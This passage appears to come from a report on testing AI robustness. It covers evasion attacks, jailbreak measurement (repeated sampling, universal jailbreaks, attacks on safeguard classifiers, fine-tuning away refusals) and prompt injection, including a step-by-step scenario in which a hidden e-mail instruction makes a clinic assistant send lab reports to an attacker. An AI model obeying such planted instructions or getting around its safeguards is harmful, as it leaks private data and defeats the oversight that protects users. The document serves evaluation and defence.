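In most experiments the attacker gives the model an exact digital image. A road sign reaches the model through a camera, which makes the attack much harder. In 2024 slides for practitioners, Hammel altered a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier labelled it a speed limit of 50, with 99.9 per cent confidence. When the classifier was given a smartphone photograph of the altered picture, it returned "stop" again, with 97.6 per cent confidence. Camera noise, angle, lighting and background can each undo the effect. Larger stickers withstand these changes better, but people notice them more easily. An attacker could also average the gradient over many angles and lighting conditions, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients against randomised defences. A failed attack with faint pixel changes is therefore weak evidence that a sign reader is safe from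 stickers.

Malware detectors pose a different problem for the attacker because the altered file still has to run. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that gradients can guide changes to the features a detector measures, if the attacker can then build a working program with those features. A limit of 3 per cent per byte would be meaningless here, so the test needs a list of changes that leave the program working. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attack used the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change, then tried various changes. Trying more changes at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already been used to choose the positions that mattered.

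Evasion attacks also work in the board game Go, where the attacker plays legal moves instead of making small changes to an input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger to it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. The attacking program could query KataGo's network but had no access to its gradients.

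Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The original attacker then won no games at all, but after further training, which took 8 per cent of the compute spent on the defence, it won 92 per cent.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. A newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against the result, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute. It did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.
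- They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too.

Go should be an easy case, because the program plays far better than any human and beginners can learn to avoid the trap. The first repair is the most instructive for testing, because the program would have looked completely fixed if testers had rerun only the known attack.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

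In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred images, mentioned earlier, come from the same project, as does a study of a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The teams that came first and third in that contest relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and the winners needed just 320 queries.

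They argue on economic grounds that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that the model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers, the first of which block attackers who send many trial messages. The final decision is delayed, so attackers learn little from each attempt. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* adds that attacks without access to the model work less well on real cloud services than the success rates of over 95 per cent in research papers suggest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders can't readily query. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice,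 and that it's unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

The usual reply is that a test should measure the worst case. If an expert with the model's parameters can find a damaging change for only 5 per cent of scans, a patient guessing at changes within the same limit should not succeed more often. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes this position and describes tests with non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very limited use.

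This reply holds only if the expert searches well and the weaker attacker stays within the same limit. The re-tests show that the expert's search is often not good, and real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. Cropping a logo changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a good score at that limit puts no bound on how often the phishing pages evade detection. It therefore makes sense to base the permitted changes on what attackers in that field actually do, and then search within them as hard as possible.

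The Go attack also shows that people can exploit a weakness they didn't find themselves. Finding the ring trick took a great deal of computing, but one of the researchers then learned to play it without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't use gradients. Incident databases may lack such attacks because the successful ones went unnoticed.

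The objection is much stronger against defences that reduce accuracy than against tests. Suppose adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the clinic's classifier by 5.9 points, as it did for the CIFAR-10 record holder. The classifier would misread about 59 more letters in every 1,000, which isn't worthwhile if one patient in 1,000 tampers with a scan. Having the receptionist glance at every letter marked "urgent" would probably do more good. But the clinic can't make that choice well without knowing how easy the classifier is to fool.

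### Which high-risk uses the test informs

Evasion tests are most useful where someone gains from a wrong answer and controls the input, as is often the case in biometrics. If people prove their identity by uploading a photograph, the attacker may control every pixel, so the laboratory test is close to the real threat. At a border gate, the camera takes the picture, and leaderboard scores are little help in predicting whether an attack would work there. Testers need to put real people in front of the camera, with printed patterns or accessories and in varied light.

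Fraud detection systems face the most motivated attackers, who can try repeatedly and see which payments go through. An evasion test should limit its changes to what a fraudster can easily alter, such as the amount or timing of a payment, since the age of an account is much harder to fake. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts financial fraud detection, so one of the best uses for evasion testing falls largely outside the tier that might require it.

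For medical images, the usefulness of an evasion test depends largely on how the images reach the classifier. Someone who can alter files between the scanner and the classifier could usually replace the whole scan, and access controls are a better defense against that. The test is more useful where patients or outside clinics submit their own images, or where a diagnosis triggers a payment.

Evasion tests that limit how far an input can be changed are of little use for software that ranks job applications or university admissions essays. An applicant may legitimately rewrite every sentence, so the amount of change can't distinguish an attack from an honest improvement. When a language model does the ranking, the more likely attack is a hidden line of text instructing it to put the candidate first.

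## Experiments on jailbreaks

Jailbreak tests are harder to score than evasion tests, where someone has already labelled every scan. The attacker can write anything and the model can reply with anything, so the testers have to decide which replies count as failures. Those decisions can change the reported failure rate as much as a change of model would.

A jailbreak test measures whether a model's safeguards hold, not whether the model has a dangerous ability. A small model that knows no microbiology might answer a request about growing a pathogen with two pages of nonsense. A careless judge would count that as a successful attack, even though the answer puts nobody in more danger. To learn what a model knows, testers need a separate capability test, preferably on a version with few or no safeguards.

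Developers can no longer rely on the jailbreak tax, the drop in answer quality that early research suggested jailbreaks cause. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, including 19 that hid the request and the answer in a cipher. Timm, Struppek and colleagues cite the paper in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks leading models in cooperation with their developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI's jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

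### The main kinds of jailbreak

An optimised suffix is a string of text, often gibberish, that a program attaches to a forbidden request. The program uses the model's gradient to choose which tokens to swap, much as an evasion attack uses it to adjust pixels. But unlike pixels, text can't change in tiny steps, so the search is slow and unreliable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to write a 20-token suffix.

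In repeated sampling, the attacker sends the same request many times with trivial changes, such as random capital letters, until the model answers one version. This works because language models choose their words partly at random and react unpredictably to small changes in a prompt.

Many-turn persuasion spreads the request over a conversation so that no single message looks harmful. A filter that checks one message at a time can easily miss the attack. These attacks are hard to automate because each message should depend on the last reply. Timm and colleagues, for example, used only scripted follow-up messages.

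Another language model can also write the attacks, as in an automated attack search. Its operators may show it earlier attempts and their scores, or train it on them so that it gets better at beating a particular defence.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Someone planning an attack will have dozens of questions, and a universal jailbreak saves them from finding a new jailbreak for each one.

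### How testers arrive at a rate

Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI describe each step of their test in unusual detail. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The harmful intent is obvious in half of them, and the other half are technical questions chosen because they have no likely innocent use.

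They then built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, 1,000 by random combination and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Running all of them on every request would have cost too much, so they first tested each jailbreak on eight requests per field. Only those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal in a field if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in that field.

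Three automated evaluators judged each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. To check them, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 replies. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 per cent of the harmful ones. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90 per cent of requests would get this score:

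0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023 ≈ 69%

It would miss the 75 per cent mark, which a jailbreak could reach only by working on about 98 per cent of requests. In biology, where the evaluators missed a third of the harmful replies, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 per cent. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because ten jailbreaks did pass in biology against one model, Grok 4.3. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published count. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it doesn't affect the comparison between models.

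With a larger attack budget, the judge wrongly flagging harmless replies becomes the bigger problem. A judge that flags 2.3 per cent of harmless replies may be accurate enough when testers try each request once. If they try each request up to 100 times and stop at the first reported success, the same judge would report a success on about 90 per cent of requests even if the model never gave any help, which would make the results useless.

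An attacker model can also learn to exploit the judge. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to repeat a target phrase many times. This earned a high score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but the score did not measure the strength of the defence. Because of such exploits, the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Definitions of success also differ. Timm and colleagues generally required a reply to contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Many replies that fail this test would pass the one in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) counted any reply with information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete.

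### How success grows with attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested repeated sampling on the leading models of 2024. They took 159 harmful requests, scrambled and recapitalised the letters at random, and tried each request up to 10,000 times. A program screened the replies, and people reviewed every one it flagged.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the harmful requests when asked once in plain text, 41 per cent after 100 altered attempts at each request, and 78 per cent after 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 89 per cent after 10,000 attempts, and with half after only 100, at a total cost of $9. A provider could truthfully have described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 99.4 per cent safe or 22 per cent safe, depending on how many attempts the test allowed.

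With 500 attempts, altering the text of a request was between 3.5 and 22 times as effective as repeating it unchanged. No particular alteration explained the success, and a prompt that had succeeded once worked again only about 20 per cent of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking any such test by dividing the number of different replies by the number of attempts. A result near 1 suggests that the attempts were different from one another.

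Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by about 1.9. At 10,000 attempts it is 0.25. If the pattern continued, 100,000 attempts would give:

−ln(ASR) ≈ 0.25 / 1.9 ≈ 0.13, so ASR ≈ 88%

Forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law. It argues that a faster rise reported at very large N is consistent with the small size of the test sets. A success rate of 78 per cent on 159 requests leaves only about 35 unbroken, so the far end of the curve depends on a few hard requests.

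The number of attempts needed also depends on the strength of the attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined repeated sampling with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented examples of compliance, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74 per cent of requests. A budget of 1,000 attempts would therefore be enough to reach that rate with the combined attack but not with repeated sampling alone. A rule that set only the number of attempts would let a provider pick the weaker attack.

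### Twelve defences against an attacker that adapts

Repeated sampling succeeded on 52 per cent of harmful requests to a model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to resist such requests. Nasr and colleagues later attacked the same defence with a model trained to beat it, and succeeded on 100 per cent of the requests they used from the same collection.

Circuit Breakers was one of twelve defences that they re-tested. Two of these, Circuit Breakers and RPO, mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection. They use four approaches:

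- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after any outside material.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

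The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose search that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead picked the method they thought most likely to work on each one. For seven of the defences, they ran both a standard fixed attack and their own adaptive search on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which acted as an agent with tools such as e-mail:

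| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent, but the adaptive search reached 96 per cent. Against RPO, 98 per cent of attacks by a trained attacker model succeeded, as did 96 per cent of gradient attacks. StruQ failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker evaded it every time.

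Results from the fixed attack were a poor guide to how often the adaptive search would succeed. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defence and in 47 to 81 per cent with one. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

These attackers had some advantages that a stranger wouldn't, such as seeing the filters' confidence scores. But the searches that succeeded on Gemini typically needed only 13 to 46 queries, and keeping a defence secret gave limited protection. Against MELON on another model, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95 per cent with it. Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences didn't include systems that plan all their actions before reading outside text,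 because an attack in that text usually can't change the plan.

They also compared the search with people, in a competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The comparison used 29 prompt injection problems, each a different combination of task, model and defence. On each problem, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent of them within 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because the search ran once on each problem while up to several hundred people attempted it. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

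In 2025, automated search was about as good at finding jailbreaks as a strong human attacker, and a crowd of people was better than either. Attacker models have improved since then, so a developer who relies on that comparison today would probably underestimate them.

### Has it become harder?

AISI also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, because a regulator can learn little from a success rate about how much effort an attack takes. In biological misuse tests of two leading models released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The testers used an already public jailbreak on the first model but had to invent one for the second.

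That is a fortyfold increase, though seven hours is still less than a working day for one expert. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The time also depends on the tester's skill and prior knowledge, so two teams could report very different times for the same model.

The increase is also uneven. AISI found that some recent models were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that models were often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a red-teamer says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, but that less protected kinds of request take closer to 10 minutes.

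In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack on classifiers, separate models that block harmful exchanges and were the strongest defences then in use. Anthropic's classifiers had allowed only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. An attacker normally learns only whether the classifier blocked a message, so if it blocks every attempt, the attacker can't tell which attempts were slightly better. AISI's method starts with nearly harmless text and gradually mixes in more of the harmful request. At each stage it looks for messages that the classifier only just blocks or only just allows, because these reveal small improvements in the attack.

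| Classifier | Average score on harmful questions | Best of 50 attempts | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
| The same, with better prompting | 68% | 80.4% | | |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained. Random changes to the text, which repeated sampling relies on, failed completely even against basic classifiers, so Best-of-N results from 2024 are weak evidence about a system with this kind of protection.

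The method required much more than the few hundred dollars. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. An ordinary customer who triggered the classifier hundreds of thousands of times would probably lose access, and AISI recommends that developers look for this kind of pattern across many messages. A test that ignores account bans measures only the classifier and may well underestimate the protection the whole system provides.

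FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 show how far apart the companies were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Having experts choose the jailbreaks raised the share that worked on Grok 4.5 from 6 to 77 per cent, but mostly because the experts concentrated on the same weak points that random combinations had exposed. Newer models weren't always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of its predecessor's universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had about as many or more in each of the other fields.

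The zeros are encouraging but limited, because Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which don't change in response to the target. They left out methods like AISI's because of the expense. Their results show that two companies had blocked these static attacks, but AISI's work gives reason to expect that more expensive attacks would still have worked.

OpenAI has since reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure is compatible with FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figure appears to describe the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the public service, where further classifiers can block an answer that the model would have given. The attacks and definitions of success also differed.

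In the system card for the released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company says it reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods and also made new automated attacks. As with the repaired Go program, the new attacks are better evidence because rerunning old ones only confirms that known weaknesses were repaired.

Models from the best-defended companies have clearly become harder to jailbreak, mostly on the subjects those companies worry about most. Someone who wants dangerous help can choose the least-defended model that knows enough, so improvements at two companies give limited protection while others lag behind.

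### When anyone can download the model

All of these tests assume that the developer controls the system. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an attacker can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals instead of using jailbreak prompts. AISI reports that basic techniques do this cheaply, and that anyone running the model can switch off filters that are separate from it. The developer can't ban the user or fix copies that have already been downloaded.

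Jailbreaking has become so common that Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests for FAR.AI's test.

If an open-weight model resists 99 per cent of jailbreak prompts, that may matter to a company that wants to build a well-behaved chatbot on it, but it shows almost nothing about what a determined person could do with a downloaded copy. A more useful test would have experts fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do.

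Developers can try to limit that ability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An attacker who has the missing data may be able to restore some of the knowledge. A developer who relies on filtering therefore also needs to test the model against fine-tuning, with a stated amount of data and computing power.

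Some companies let customers fine-tune even closed models on the company's servers, and AISI warns that this access can open new weaknesses. A test through the ordinary chat window wouldn't find them.

Strong safeguards on closed models still matter, even though open-weight models exist. AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Good safeguards on the most capable closed models can delay general access to a new ability for about that long, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

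### Where the result should count

Jailbreak testing matters most when a developer's case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards, as with Astra. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then argued that they reduced the risk enough. That argument includes no other limit on what a malicious user could do if the safeguards fail. The EU's code of practice likewise requires more testing of the safeguards a company relies on most.

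At this level the test needs a stated budget, a judge with known error rates and attackers who adapt to the actual defences. It also has to be separate from the capability test that put the model in the tier, because more capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI found almost no correlation between general ability and robustness, with differences in ability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation.

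For a model shown to lack the dangerous ability, a jailbreak is mostly an embarrassment, and the capability test matters more. A clinic's assistant is a little different because a wrong dose can hurt someone, but the patient who tricks it into recommending one is usually the person at risk and could quickly find a dose elsewhere. A reasonable test would be a few hundred prompts about medicines, rerun after each update, with a pharmacist checking the answers. Weeks of expert attacks would be better spent on a model that could help someone hurt thousands of people.

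## Experiments on prompt injection

Testers score a jailbreak by what the model writes, but they have to score an indirect prompt injection by what the assistant does, because the harm comes from actions such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file. The result of an injection test therefore depends on the whole system around the model.

### One stream of text

An agent works in a loop. The surrounding program assembles a single text from the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything the tools have returned so far. The model continues the text. If the continuation is a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* notes that current agents generally need this mixture of trusted instructions and outside data. (CAISI, the US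 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still the US AI Safety Institute when it released the study in January 2025.)

Developers can put markers around outside data and train the model to give that data less authority. But the markers are also text, and the training produces only a tendency, which clever wording can overcome.

Teaching the model to ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't work either, because much of the clinic's mail contains legitimate requests. A family doctor's letter may ask for an appointment within two weeks, and the assistant should book one. An attacker's request to forward laboratory reports arrives in the same mailbox and may be just as polite.

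At the clinic, an injection could go like this:

1. The attacker e-mails the clinic a message with a hidden instruction. This takes no password.
2. The receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, and the program adds every message, including the planted one, to the model's text.
4. The model treats the planted instruction as part of its job. It requests two more tool calls, one to find the latest laboratory reports and one to send them to the attacker.
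5. The program runs both calls, because the assistant's account may read reports and send mail.
6. The receptionist receives an ordinary summary and notices nothing.

The model makes its mistake at step 4, but the harm happens at step 5. The same mistake would leak no laboratory reports if the assistant's account couldn't open them, and it could do much more harm if the hospital connected the assistant to its payment system. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. It adds that attackers don't have to pick a victim, since they can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes.

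### How AgentDojo builds a test

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a simulated workplace that many later studies have used. Its four environments (an office suite, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and an online bank) have working tools and invented data.

Each environment has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The researchers paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

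40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

The experiments put the attack text where an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an e-mail, and where the agent would read it while doing the user's task. Otherwise, an agent that never read the attack might appear to have resisted it.

After each run, a short program checks whether the e-mail was sent or the money was transferred. The researchers chose a program over a language model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The program also avoids much of the scoring error that affects jailbreak tests.

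AgentDojo reports three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that never opened an e-mail would have an attack success rate of zero, so the security score means little without the other two scores. Weak models can also look secure. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control, in which testers give the agent the injection task as an ordinary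 request. If the agent fails even then, a failed attack using that task is not evidence of resistance.

The original results varied greatly by environment. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92 per cent of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent read. One travel attack never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and e-mail out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two. The score counts that as a failed attack even if the agent leaked the information, which a hospital would still consider harmful.

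According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer environment called AgentDyn has longer tasks, includes some helpful third-party instructions, and requires the agent to plan as it goes. A defence that makes an agent ignore all outside instructions could do well on security there but fail many of the ordinary tasks.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest standard attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office environment and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases.

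The testers measured success on tasks they hadn't used to develop the attacks, so the results weren't just due to overfitting. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's system.

CAISI also added more damaging goals: running a program from an unknown web address, sending out all of a user's cloud files, and e-mailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied. The average success rate was 57 per cent across five goals, which ranged from a harmless e-mail to a ransom demand, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. Running a malicious script was among the more successful attacks and one of the most dangerous, because it can enable many other attacks. Providers should report the success rate for each goal separately, because an average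 does not show these differences.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have risen to nearly 100 per cent, so some cases must have been far harder than others, and repetition helped little with those. In these experiments, writing a better attack added 70 percentage points, while repeating attacks added 23. The two figures come from different sets of goals, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a tester's time is better spent on new attacks.

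### Rates for current agents

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives injection rates for several kinds of work. The company's main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocked dangerous tool calls.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
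|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, mixed tasks | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Fixed attacks, mixed tasks | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
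| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The success rate per attempt matters most when an attacker sends the same e-mail to many similar assistants. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, an e-mail sent to a thousand assistants would hijack about one of them. The success rate per scenario is a better guide when an attacker keeps trying against one hospital. By that measure, the stronger attacker succeeded in 95 per cent of the coding scenarios.

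The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan, the security company that ran them, had trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. This raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent of attempts when the model thought before acting and no probes were used. Opus 5 resisted the first attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but was worse at resisting the second.

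Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This objection is fair for a system built for one company but weaker for software that anyone can buy, because an attacker could get a copy of the clinic's assistant and practise on it.

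The coding results also illustrate how one safeguard can weaken another. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Under the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is much more resistant, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. But a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the attacks that a customer would face.

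Comparisons between companies are harder. The fixed attacks in the table come from Gray Swan, which collected them in public competitions. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against the strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most others. Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants hadn't attacked, because attacks work better on the models they were written for. All these scores therefore measure resistance to attacks written for other models. Gray Swan also tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

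VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 didn't break down injection rates by kind of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements without giving absolute rates. OpenAI has since called GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the common robustness tests have become too easy for the company's latest models, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses before release.

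A test on which every attack fails may be too easy. The security vendor PromptArmor attacks agents during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but if the claim is right, any other benchmark with a clean result for that model missed attacks that work.

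### Defences that testers can only measure

Training, warnings in the prompt and filters all make an injection less likely to work. Their design doesn't show how much less likely, so testers have to attack them to find out. The result holds only for attackers about as skilled as the testers. Nasr and colleagues beat twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which shows how far off the first measurement of a defence can be. Some of the filters also kept the agent from finishing much of its ordinary work.

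Even two filters from the same company can differ greatly in how well they work. In Anthropic's browser tests, which allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0 per cent for the model by itself, 7.6 per cent with the company's older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with its newer ones. A customer who knew only that the product had an injection filter couldn't have told which of the two sets of safeguards it used. Anthropic wrote that even 1 per cent was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

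Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a bigger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A provider's statement that it trained on a million attacks is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the provider also shows how much the attacks differed.

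### Designs that testers can check

Other defences limit what a hijacked model can do. The simplest in AgentDojo was a tool filter. Before reading any outside text, the model picks the tools the user's request needs, and the program switches off the rest. If the receptionist asks for a summary, the assistant can read mail but not send it, so an order to forward reports can't work. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5 per cent.

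The tool filter fails if the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17 per cent of cases. Answering a patient's e-mail, for example, requires both reading and sending. The filter also fails if the agent can't determine which tools it will need until it has read something.

CaMeL, a more elaborate design, handles some of these cases. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, it uses two models and an interpreter, the program that carries out the plan:

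- A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the plan.
- A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no access to tools.
- The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the mail and send the summary to Dr Khan. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Dr Khan's address in the staff directory. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't add steps to the plan.

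A harder case is a request to send a report to whatever address a family doctor has given in an e-mail, because an attacker could supply the address. The interpreter records that the address came from outside text, so a rule can block the message or ask the receptionist to confirm it.

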